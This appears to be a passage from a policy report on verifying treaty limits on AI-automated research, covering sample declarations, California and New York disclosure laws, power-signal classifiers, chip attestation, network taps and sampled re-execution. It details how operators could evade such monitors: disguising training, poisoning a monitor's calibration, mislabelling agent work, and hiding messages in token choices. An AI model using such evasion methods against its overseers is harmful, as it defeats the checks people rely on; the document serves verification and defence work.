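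**Capital share of research spending.** This is the part of the research budget that buys compute:

capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100.

The total includes wages and other costs. As agents take over work from people, the share should rise. It also rises when the laboratory does a bigger training run, when chips become more expensive, or when someone wastes compute. The figures come from ordinary accounting. Chan and colleagues rate their sensitivity as moderate because the ratio reveals no techniques.

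**Researcher headcount.** This entry would cover the number and seniority of researchers in each team, excluding business staff and people who build products on existing models. Chan and colleagues would also include how much performance varies between researchers, measured by, for example, salaries, compute budgets or the amount of code each person contributes. A fall in headcount could mean that agents are replacing people, and a wider variation in performance could mean that some researchers gain far more from agents than others. But headcount may stay high or even grow until automation is nearly complete, because people become more valuable while a few steps still depend on them. The sensitivity is moderate to high, mostly because of the pay data. Headcount is one of the few entries that a verifier could check from abroad, because outsiders can estimate staff numbers from sites such as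 LinkedIn.

**Researchers' time.** Tracking software would classify what is on each researcher's screen, and the laboratory would report the average and median share of time spent on each activity. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing agents and reviewing their work would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss time spent thinking away from the computer, and an hour of review may be more tiring than an hour of coding. New company priorities can also change the figures. Reporting broad categories would reveal fairly little to competitors, but staff may object to the surveillance.

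**AI use in high-stakes decisions.** Each time the laboratory launches a large training run, divides compute between teams or releases a model, the people involved would fill in a short survey on whether AI proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the documents or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged, and what oversight they exercised. This measure comes closest to what a ban on unapproved research is about. It also depends most on the honesty of respondents, who may want to appear to have made the decision themselves. Chan and colleagues rate it as highly sensitive because it exposes a company's strategy and decision-making.

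**AI permission lists** set out what agents may do, such as changing production code or starting a training run, and what human review each action needs. Companies have to make these decisions anyway, so producing the list is mostly a matter of writing them down. The list records policy, which may differ from practice, since managers may grant exceptions freely or people may approve requests without reading them. A detailed list could also show an attacker where security is weak, so it is moderately to highly sensitive. A summary, such as "agents may not change production code on their own", would be safer to share.

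Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the more sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. A national total would protect each company's plans from a rival state, but it could also hide a laboratory that had automated far more of its research than the others. Suppose a country has five laboratories of equal size, and AI leads 10% of the research in each. If one laboratory went to 100%, the national figure would rise only to 28%.

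### A sample declaration

The declaration below covers one laboratory for a 90-day quarter. All the numbers are invented, and every chip is assumed to be the same type and to cost $2 an hour.

| Entry | Declared (invented) |
|---|---|
| AI chips installed | 200,000 |
| Chip-hours available | 432 million |
| – training | 90 million |
| – experiments and evaluation | 100 million |
| – internal inference | 30 million |
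| – external inference | 170 million |
| – idle or under repair | 42 million |
| Electricity used | 528 gigawatt-hours |
| Revenue from customers | $510 million |
| Research spending: compute | $440 million |
| Research spending: payroll for 800 researchers | $200 million |
| Research spending: other | $60 million |
| Capital share of research spending | 63% |
| Researchers' time spent reviewing AI work | 25% |
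| Experiments run | 1.2 million |
| High-stakes decisions | 40, of which 14 adopted an AI recommendation largely unchanged |
| Permission list (summary) | A person must approve every experiment |

**Chip-hours and energy.** The verifier can count the chips and multiply by the 2,160 hours in the quarter, which gives the declared 432 million chip-hours. The hours declared for the five uses must add up to the same total. Electricity use provides a separate check. Suppose a busy chip draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, and an idle one draws 0.5. The declared hours would then need 528 gigawatt-hours. If the meter showed 560, the extra 32 gigawatt-hours would be enough to keep chips busy for 40 million hours that the laboratory had declared idle, or to power undeclared chips for about 25 million hours. This check is coarse because a 5% error in the assumed power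 could hide about 20 million busy chip-hours, two thirds of the hours declared as internal inference.

**Spending.** Spending records could expose a laboratory that mislabelled its own agents as customers, which energy and chip-hour totals would miss. Suppose it used 60 million chip-hours for internal inference and listed half of them as external. Its declared total would still match the metered total. But the declared external inference cost $340 million and brought in $510 million, a margin of one third. With only 140 million chip-hours going to customers, the same margin would produce revenue of $420 million. The laboratory would have to invent $90 million of revenue or report a lower margin, and either would have to match the accounts it gives to investors and tax authorities. Free users complicate the comparison because they use external inference and pay nothing, so the laboratory would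 also need to declare how much they used. The check fails if the "customer" is a friendly firm that pays real money to do the laboratory's research for it.

**Payroll.** A laboratory could make its research look less automated by counting product engineers as researchers. The declared payroll averages $250,000 per researcher for the quarter. If the laboratory claimed 1,600 researchers on the same payroll, the average would fall to $125,000. The verifier could compare that figure with tax records and advertised salaries.

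**Time and approvals.** In one quarter, 800 researchers work about 500 hours each, or 400,000 hours in total. They spend 25% of that time, 100,000 hours, on review. This allows five minutes for each of the 1.2 million experiments, even if they review nothing else. The verifier then has good reason to ask what a person can learn about an experiment in five minutes, even if the permission list is accurate and every approval is genuine. If the number of experiments doubled in the next quarter and the other entries stayed the same, the time would fall to two and a half minutes.

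Some entries are less informative to a verifier than they seem. If internal inference doubled to 60 million chip-hours on newly rented chips, the capital share would rise only from 63% to 66%, and spending the same amount on a larger training run would have the same effect. A verifier also cannot tell from the arithmetic whether a person or an agent designed an experiment.

Quarterly reports would also be too infrequent to verify a compulsory wait, since a 60-day wait could begin and end between two reports. Laboratories would need to supplement them with notices when a model finished training and again before they used it for research. Under New START, the nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia similarly exchanged data every six months and notified each other when weapons moved or left service.

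### What companies must already disclose

Some developers already have to tell a government about the models they use internally. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with over 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months by default.

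Developers submit the summaries through a confidential channel, and the law exempts them from public records requests, according to Plural Policy, a service that tracks legislation. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The law also protects whistleblowers. But it lets developers decide how to assess the risk, and it doesn't require a figure for how much research AI does. A company could automate most of its research, judge the danger to be small and submit a summary that said little about the automation.

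New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, although the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Bodkin and colleagues. It builds on California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours. Congress could still override both laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses proposals for a federal law that would stop US states from making their own rules, and reports that Amodei wants any such law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

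The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. For its most capable models, a signatory sends the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model's risks. The code calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including during development, but the report is due around the time the model goes on the European market. A company could therefore use a model internally for a great deal of research before the AI Office received any information about it.

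Amodei's proposed legislation, as Parekh summarises it, would narrow this gap by requiring a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or enters internal use. The assessments would go to the company's own government, which could use them to prepare a declaration to other states. But no current duty obliges that government to make a declaration, and a rival that received one would have no way to check it.

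### Whether a declaration needs a cut-off

Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of a metric would mean that the risk is too high, an objection that applies to every entry in the sample. They observe that Anthropic and OpenAI have published many figures on automation but have not proposed a level at which any figure would trigger a limit. They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, several of whom doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of runaway progress it is meant to prevent.

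Chan and colleagues point out that AI could do nearly all of AI research while one remaining step, such as setting the overall direction, still limited the pace. Automating that step might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. Under a treaty limit of 90%, automation of 89% could therefore be harmless one year and disastrous the next. Most of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened.

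Nuclear safeguards have used a somewhat arbitrary cut-off for decades. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, although the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing, and some critics have long argued that it is too high. It works as a standard for planning inspections because states accepted it, and it does not have to mark the exact point at which danger begins. Negotiators could similarly choose a cut-off for automation, though they would have far less physics to guide them and would need to revise it much more often.

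A declaration can be useful even if the states never agree on a level. It commits a state to specific statements that later evidence can contradict, as North Korea's did, and it gives inspectors questions to ask, such as what happens in those five minutes of review. It may also calm fears. Panda argues that uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities encourages governments to plan for the worst case, and that good verification helps them avoid this. A government that regularly sees a rival's figures, and has some way to test them, has less reason to assume that the rival has already automated everything.

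A declaration without a cut-off cannot show that anyone has broken a limit. The parties could partly make up for this by agreeing to respond to changes instead of levels. For example, they might have to hold talks within two weeks whenever the share of research led by AI rose by more than ten percentage points in a quarter. Anthropic's share rose steeply enough between February and August 2026 to have triggered such talks at least once.

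## Telling workloads apart by hardware signals

The laboratory in the sample declaration reported 90 million chip-hours of training, 100 million of experiments and evaluation, and 200 million of inference. A verifier can check the total by counting chips and reading the electricity meter, but it needs other evidence to check the split among these uses. It could have each chip produce a signed report of the software it is running, or put sensors around the chips and infer the type of job from their physical behaviour.

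### Signed reports from the chip

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about what code or model it is running. Recent Nvidia AI chips offer it as part of Confidential Computing, a feature that lets companies rent machines without exposing their data to the machines' owner.

During production, the manufacturer places a secret number, the private key, inside each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only a holder of the private key can make a signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. When the chip starts up, a small program built into the hardware checks that the manufacturer has signed the next piece of software before running it. In this process, called secure boot, each piece checks the one after it. The chip also computes a hash of each piece, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and stores these hashes as a record called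 a measurement.

The verifier then sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with the measurement, so the inspected party cannot reuse an old answer. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software both sides approved. Current chips mostly measure their own built-in software, so trusted software would also have to hash the AI program and the model's parameters before each job.

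A valid signature proves that something holding the chip's private key reported those hashes after the verifier asked. If the inspected party extracts the key, it can forge reports on any computer. Scher and Thiergart raise this problem for chips that report their location, and it also applies to chips that report their workloads. An approved program might also load and run other code that nobody measured. And a hash identifies a program but doesn't show what people use it for.

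In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think that on-chip features could eventually give smaller margins of error than any other method, but that states may have to replace insecure chips first. Scher and Thiergart similarly doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Much recent research has therefore looked at what a verifier could learn without trusting the chip.

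### What training and inference look like from outside

A training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes some data. A backward pass then calculates how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and the optimizer applies the changes. Inference needs only forward passes, so training uses about three times as much energy for the same amount of text. But a busy chip can draw similar power during training and inference, so the verifier has to look at how the power varies over time.

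The optimizer update is the most recognisable moment in training. Memory speed limits it more than arithmetic does, so power dips briefly. In a large training run, thousands of chips also compute at the same time and then pause together about once a second to exchange their corrections. Inference has no steady rhythm like this. A chip processes a user's prompt in a burst of heavy arithmetic, then generates the answer one token at a time, which depends mostly on memory speed. The server keeps adding new requests and removing finished ones, which blurs any regular pattern.

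Network traffic differs for the same reason. Training sends bursts of corrections between all the chips in the run, while heavy inference traffic stays within the group of chips that holds the model.

Memory use is a weaker clue. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores gradients and the optimizer's running averages as well as the parameters. Inference often needs two bytes per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters, training would take about 1.1 terabytes and inference 140 gigabytes. But inference servers also store intermediate results for each conversation, and many reserve nearly all the spare memory in advance, so a chip whose memory is full could be doing either.

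The ordinary processors beside the AI chips prepare data during training and manage queues of requests during inference. They do much more work when an agent runs programs or searches files.

### How well classifiers work

Chips already report some of these signals to the software that manages them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of half-minute samples as training or not training, but it mistook about 3% of the non-training samples for training. At a site with 10,000 chips running only inference, that would mean about 300 false alarms at any moment, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that persisted.

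Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to fool the classifier and retraining it on the disguises. In the last round, the attacker had a copy of the classifier and ran training only while the copy estimated the probability of training at below 30%. Such tactics escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of the attacks in this round that it had not seen before. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips.

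All these figures depend on the readings being genuine. An operator who controls the software could record the readings from a permitted job and replay them during a forbidden one. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on language models absent from its training data.

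They also tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The classifier detected three at least 99% of the time, even when that disguise was new to it. The fourth was to train only a small add-on to the model and hide each update among ordinary inference. The classifier detected this one 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, but adding a rule that checked for the optimizer's power dip raised detection to at least 98%.

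Both classifiers learned from examples of training workloads. A verifier could instead record only the work that the inspected party has declared and treat anything different as suspicious. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 GPU running a small language model. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden in declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

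The monitor is most vulnerable during the original recording, when the inspected party might secretly train a model. Kimpson found that adding 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold made the best-disguised training undetectable, without causing any false alarms that might have warned the verifier. Inspectors would therefore have to control the machine during recording and later test the monitor with disguised training of their own. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, because the monitor reacted the same way to scientific computing and to a training program that discarded every update, so the model learned nothing.

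In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify a rival state's workloads by power use, but more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to its code. Kimpson's results support the second claim, but only for one chip and an opponent who did not adapt to the monitor.

### One meter for a whole building

Metering a whole data centre would be far simpler than putting a sensor on every chip, which would be expensive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that searches the building's power use for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. In tests on simulated power data, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate, using a meter that took at least two readings a second. However, there were no real measurements to check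 the simulation of inference against.

The best disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the detection method still caught 87% of these runs within a day. In a test on a small model, training with this disguise took 93% more computing to reach the same result. A large battery that smooths the building's power use might be a cheaper disguise. To counter it, the verifier would need a meter between the battery and the chips.

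Some permitted work has the same rhythm as training. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk evaluation, in which a laboratory runs a model through a large set of test questions. AI research involves a lot of this, so the method could mistake an agent testing a finished model for one training a new model. It is also likely to mistake reinforcement learning for inference, because the practice attempts look like inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the signatures of training and inference may become harder to separate as the two converge.

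Power is an even less reliable guide to how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out that the energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved. An operator could run the declared work on data that needs little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. On an Nvidia A100, they built a schedule that hid work equal to 41% of the machine's declared capacity without raising its energy use above what an honest run might need. Their worst-case estimate was 116%, which can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a less precise number format that the chip processes faster. Re-running the declared work would reduce the estimate to 34%, but only if the verifier also knew the chip's clock speed, which no method in use today can reliably establish.

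### Whether agents have a signature

These classifiers distinguish training from inference, and some also recognise work unrelated to AI, but none has a category for agents. Operators can tell agents from chatbots in their own records. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) compared several Microsoft services, including an office chatbot and an agent that searches company documents to answer complex questions. A typical agent session called the model 13 times, against three for the chatbot, and the agent's software made 89% of those calls without new input from the user. The servers could also reuse 80% of the text the agent sent to the model, against 27% for the chatbot, because each of the agent's calls repeated most of the previous one.

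Coding agents show a similar pattern. *CacheWise* (2026) reports that half of their sessions lasted more than 36 minutes, and that requests triggered by a finished tool call were typically 20 times as common as requests from users. But long sessions don't keep the chips busy throughout. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which examined a day's use of three commercial agents, found that sessions spent far more time idle than running.

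An agent's use of ordinary processors might be the clue most visible from outside. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025), Raj, Kundu and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and Intel, ran five types of agent on two computers. When agents searched a large collection of documents, the search took more than 80% of the running time, and the ordinary processor used 61% of the energy above the idle level. For an agent that solved maths problems with an online calculator, the model took 77% to 88% of the time. The ordinary processor and the AI chip mostly took turns working.

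A verifier could not easily turn this into a test. The agent with the highest processor use was answering questions from documents, an everyday commercial task. The results also depended on the equipment. Running programs took up to 38% of the coding agent's time on one computer and up to 65% on the other, whose AI chip finished its part of the work faster. A fixed threshold could therefore classify the same agent differently after a hardware upgrade.

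Normal efforts to save money would hide the pattern further. Raj and colleagues propose a scheduling method that has the AI chip work on one group of requests while the ordinary processor handles another, so neither has to wait. An operator who adopted it for speed would also remove much of the alternation that a verifier might look for. Large services also obscure the pattern by running many sessions at once. In Microsoft's data, each session of the document-searching agent used 4.5 separate installations of its models on average, so a sensor on any one machine would pick up fragments of many unrelated sessions. An operator can also run the tools in another building or on the customer's own computer.

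Research agents might be even harder to recognise by processor use, because some of their most important tool calls start experiments on AI chips. Sensors would then detect a mix of inference and small training runs. That mix would be a reasonable sign of AI research, but companies that adapt models for customers also produce it.

### Limiting the connections between chips

A verifier could make forbidden training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. The slow connections described earlier, between groups of, say, 128 chips, would do this, and Scher and Thiergart call them "especially promising". Slowing the connections would probably require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need physical access to the data centre but not access to the code.

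If each of the 128 chips in a group generates 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the group sends out about half a megabyte a second. A connection limited to 10 megabytes a second therefore leaves plenty of room for prompts and answers. But if the operator tries to train a model of 500 billion parameters across many such groups, each full set of corrections to the parameters takes up a terabyte and needs 28 hours to pass through the connection. If the computation for each training step takes ten seconds, the chips will spend almost all their time waiting.

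An operator could shorten the wait by using existing training methods that exchange corrections only once every few hundred steps. Exchanging them every 500 steps would leave about 83 minutes between exchanges, and compressing the corrections a hundredfold would reduce each exchange to 17 minutes. The model might learn less from the same amount of computing, but the connection would no longer prevent the training run. Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification, and the parties would probably have to lower the limit as methods improved. They would also need cameras and sealed equipment, since someone could carry out a terabyte on a portable drive.

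The limit would do little to slow the small experiments that research agents run. At the efficiency assumed earlier for a well-run training job, 128 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²³ operations in a month. That is enough for many experiments, but a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 750 times as much. Assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour, Anthropic's April project on weak supervision would have occupied 128 H100s for about three days.

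### Chips that both sides can trust

Attestation has a deeper problem between rival states, because the verifier has to trust whoever made the chip. If China declared a data centre full of Huawei chips, American inspectors would check signatures made with keys that a Chinese company had installed. China has similar doubts about American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

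Neither side could easily settle such a dispute by examining the hardware. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a hidden function might need only a tiny fraction of them. Checking that a scan of a chip's physical layout matches its published design is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Detailed scanning also usually destroys the chip, so inspectors could examine only a sample. If someone had altered one chip in a thousand, inspectors would have to scan about 2,300 for a 90% chance of finding an altered one. Even a chip that matches its design could contain a flaw that its designer deliberately put there.

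Baker and colleagues suggest moving more of the checking to separate devices that both sides have inspected, such as power sensors and network taps. These can be much simpler than an AI chip, and states could add some of them to existing data centres. But the inspected party would still worry about what the devices revealed, because researchers have used power and electromagnetic signals to recover the structure of AI models and even their parameters. A sensor that takes fewer measurements per second might reduce this risk, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the on-chip methods and the external devices until there is substantial further research and testing.

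Even if both sides trusted every chip and sensor, they would learn the type of computation but not its purpose. Hardware signals could help confirm that the laboratory in the sample declaration spent about 200 million chip-hours on inference, and attestation could show which model the chips ran and which program served it. But every signature would still be valid if the laboratory had falsely listed its research agents' work as external. To find the false entry, a verifier would need to see what the agents were asked to do.

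## Checking a sample of workloads by running them again

Running a sample of workloads again lets a verifier look for the false entry without reading every request. A large provider handles billions of requests a day, and most contain customers' private business. The inspected party keeps a record of everything its models received and produced. The verifier picks a few thousand entries at random, and isolated computers run those jobs again to see whether they give the recorded output. If they do, the record is probably genuine, and software can check the text on the spot and report only whether it breaks a rule.

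In June 2026 Naci Cankaya proposed a way to check a sample of workloads by running them again, using equipment that states could add to existing data centres. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and describes the paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, as a working draft, published partly so that experts will point out its mistakes. Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the inspected government and its companies work together to cheat, while the verifier's government and companies try to steal models, code and data.

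### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a research agent at the laboratory in the sample declaration prompts a model to find a bug in a training program, but the laboratory has listed the work as a customer's. The model runs on a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred chips that exchange a lot of data with one another but are connected to the outside only through monitored cables. Each of these cables has a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through without altering it.

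The tap copies the request going in and the answer coming out, along with everything else on the cable, such as file transfers, administrators' commands and other users' requests. It cannot tell them apart. It divides the stream into groups of packets, computes a hash of each group and sends out only the hashes. Together the hashes serve as a commitment, which fixes the laboratory's record without disclosing it.

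The hashes leave the tap over an optical fibre that splits in two, so both sides receive and store the same list. The laboratory computes the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap has sent nothing else. Each side records the arrival times itself, because the last digits of a timestamp from the tap could carry hidden information. The laboratory also keeps the original data, or a way to regenerate it exactly, and writes an index of which hashes belong to which request.

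Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends the list over a one-way link into a sealed evaluation environment, a small set of isolated computers inside the laboratory's data centre. If the list includes the agent's request, the laboratory must supply the original data, the index entry and the technical settings of the job. Each side has its own computer in the environment, which checks the data against the hashes, reassembles the request, runs the declared model on it and compares the new output with the recorded one. It then screens the text against the treaty's rules.

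The computers compare their results before releasing any information. If the results match and show no problem, the computers might release only a list of the hashes they checked. If the results match and show that the request broke a rule, they could release the hashes of the suspicious data. Both governments would then know which record was in dispute, but the text and the model would stay in the building.

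A laboratory fails the challenge outright if it can't produce data that match a hash, but a check can also end without a verdict. If the new output differs from the recorded one, the laboratory may have given false settings or run a different job, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers' results differ from one another, they release no output, and the parties investigate under a procedure they would need to have agreed in advance. Someone could still leak one bit of information by deliberately making those results differ, so Cankaya wants a fixed limit on the number of such faults.

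### Why the two sides need no common chip

Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust. According to Cankaya, they have failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips.

Cankaya's design instead gives each side its own computer, so each government has to trust only its own machine. The recommended version has at least three computers, one trusted by the laboratory, one by the verifier and one by a third party, with hardware and software from different suppliers. All of them receive the same data and must produce the same answer. If the verifier's computer hid part of a model in its verdict, the verdict would differ from the others and would not leave the environment. If the laboratory's computer reported compliance regardless of the data, its answer would differ from the verifier's.

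Both sides must trust the parts that carry data between the machines, but these can be simple enough to inspect. The simplest optical splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. A beam of light could still carry hidden signals in its brightness or timing, so the laboratory converts the outgoing signal into electricity and back into light, at irregular intervals. The verifier's device receives a copy to confirm that the message is unchanged.

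Re-running a large model needs powerful AI chips, which are too complex for the verifier to trust fully. In the proposed arrangement, a small, simple computer that the verifier trusts gives the job to one of these chips but withholds the recorded output. A compromised chip can't fake a match with an output it hasn't received, so it has to do the calculation.

The design also exploits a cheater's wish to stay hidden. A state that wants to cheat while remaining in the treaty has to escape detection every time, unlike a hacker who doesn't mind discovery and can try again after every failure. Cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. This would not deter a government that was ready to leave the treaty openly.

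The taps are useless if data can go around them, so much depends on guards, cameras and sealed rooms. Cankaya thinks states could keep hidden radio and power-line signals below a few kilobits a second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, one full set of corrections to a trillion-parameter model, about two terabytes, would take about 500 years to send, but a page of text explaining a new training method would take about 24 seconds. The evaluation environment, where the verifier's machines handle the laboratory's secrets, therefore needs much stricter protection than the rest of the data centre. This is more practical because the environment could be as small as three racks of equipment.

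### Where to put the taps, and what they cost

Taps are cheapest on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, last updated April 2026) puts their initial cost at less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Taps on the much faster connections inside would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% and would probably capture only random samples. For a $10 billion data centre, that is less than $1 million for the outside connections and $20 million to $150 million for the inside ones.

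Similar equipment already exists. Germany's main stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. The connections inside a rack are harder to copy traffic from because they often use copper, and a copper signal cannot be split passively as light can. Cankaya expects that suitable taps would take at least a year to reach manufacture.

A tap at the building's outer wall would often record too little of automated research. A researcher could send an agent one instruction and receive one report three weeks later, while the agent made thousands of calls to the model from a server in the same building. Taps around each pod would record those calls, as long as the agent's own software ran outside the pod. The parties would therefore have to agree on where the monitored boundary lies and what may run inside it.

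### How many requests a verifier has to check

Suppose a share f of all workloads breaks the rules and the verifier checks n of them at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of being innocent, so all n are innocent with a probability of (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If one workload in a thousand is a violation (f = 0.1%), 300 checks have a 26% chance of including at least one violation, 1,000 have a 63% chance, and 3,000 have about a 95% chance.

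The total number of workloads doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger data centre doesn't need a bigger sample. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. A daily sample of 3,000 would be one request in almost six million. If the sample contained no violations, the verifier could be 95% confident that violations made up less than 0.1% of all requests. But 0.1% is 17 million requests a day, enough for 1.3 million agent sessions like those Arya and colleagues measured at Microsoft, which typically made 13 calls to the model. To lower the limit to 0.001%, the verifier would need about 300,000 checks a day. Even if each check took 100 times as much computing as the original job, the checks would use less than 0.2% of the fleet.

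The verifier would need far fewer checks to find research agents hidden on a large scale. In the earlier example of mislabelling, the laboratory reported 170 million chip-hours of external inference, but 30 million of those were its own agents' work. If the verifier picked requests in proportion to the chip time they used, 16 picks would have a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled job. The earlier estimate based on the median researcher's spending put research agents at roughly 3.5% of OpenAI's inference, and at that share the verifier would need 85 picks for the same chance.

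These numbers depend on three conditions, and the first is that the samples are random and independent. The verifier must choose records only after the laboratory has committed to them, so that the laboratory can't know in advance which will be checked. The samples must also be spread out. Without a reliable index, the verifier can only ask for continuous stretches of traffic, because the hashes don't line up with whole requests. If 3,000 requests came from 30 stretches, and the laboratory had done all its forbidden work in a few short periods, the sample might be little better than 30 independent picks. At f = 0.1%, 30 such picks would have only a 3% chance of including any forbidden work.

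The records must also be complete, since a sample can't include a job that left no record. Re-execution makes compute accounting more useful for checking completeness, because it shows how much chip time a job needs. If the recorded jobs need far less time than the chips had available, the chips might have been idle for the rest, as the laboratory would presumably say, or they might have been running unrecorded jobs.

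Finally, the inspector must be able to recognise violations in the sample. If the inspector recognises only a share q of them, f in the formula becomes f × q. An inspector who recognised one mislabelled research job in ten would need about 170 picks in the example above, instead of 16, which is still very few. A larger sample would not help an inspector who recognised none. Screening can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of innocent requests, a sample of 3,000 would produce about 30 false alarms, but at f = 0.1% it would contain only about three real violations.

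### Why a second run can differ from the first

A model given the same prompt twice doesn't always produce the same text. Part of the variation is deliberate, because models usually choose among likely next tokens at random. A laboratory can record the random numbers it used. The rest comes from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If a computer that keeps only four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001.

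AI chips add up thousands of numbers at once, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests they process together. The order can slightly change the result, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may then be entirely different.

If honest jobs sometimes fail to match, the verifier has to tolerate some mismatches, and a cheater can exploit that tolerance. The check would easily catch a laboratory running a completely different model, but might miss a slightly altered version. That would be a serious gap during a compulsory waiting period, when a laboratory might want to keep improving a model it had declared finished.

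Tolerance also leaves room for hidden messages. Suppose an operator could choose freely between two tokens once in every hundred without failing the check. Each choice could carry one bit, so 17 billion answers a day, each 500 tokens long, could carry about 11 gigabytes past the taps. That is about a megabit a second, far more than the few kilobits a second Cankaya hopes to allow through other hidden channels.

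Cankaya proposes recording everything that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the exact parameters, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size, a single whole number, changes from moment to moment during inference. With this information, a different kind of computer can imitate the original order of addition and reproduce the result exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, an openly available model with four billion parameters. The leading laboratories' models are far larger, and the imitation program is not yet efficient.

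Other researchers accept inexact matches and use statistics to decide whether an output could have come from the declared model. Cankaya reports that one such method can also detect whether the operator ran the model with less precise numbers than declared, and that another reduced the possible rate of hidden messages by orders of magnitude.

It is still unclear whether commercial laboratories could accept a requirement for exact reproducibility. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, two AI developers, already use reproducible software for training, and Thinking Machines estimates the overhead at about 5%. But chip makers keep some of the necessary software secret, and an update to any part of it can change the rounding. A laboratory that updates its software every week would have to keep every old version working for as long as the verifier could challenge its records.

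A verifier can still re-run the model calls of an agent that searches the web or runs programs. The results of those actions may be different the next day, but the agent's software puts the original results into the next prompt, so the verifier can re-run each call using the recorded text. A match shows that the model gave that answer to that prompt, but not that the search result was genuine or what happened in an experiment that the agent started. If the experiment trained a small model, the verifier would have to sample and re-run the training separately.

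### Proofs instead of a sealed room

A zero-knowledge proof could make the evaluation environment unnecessary. This mathematical method lets one party prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. A laboratory could commit to a model's parameters and later prove that this model produced a particular answer, without any of the verifier's machines handling the parameters.

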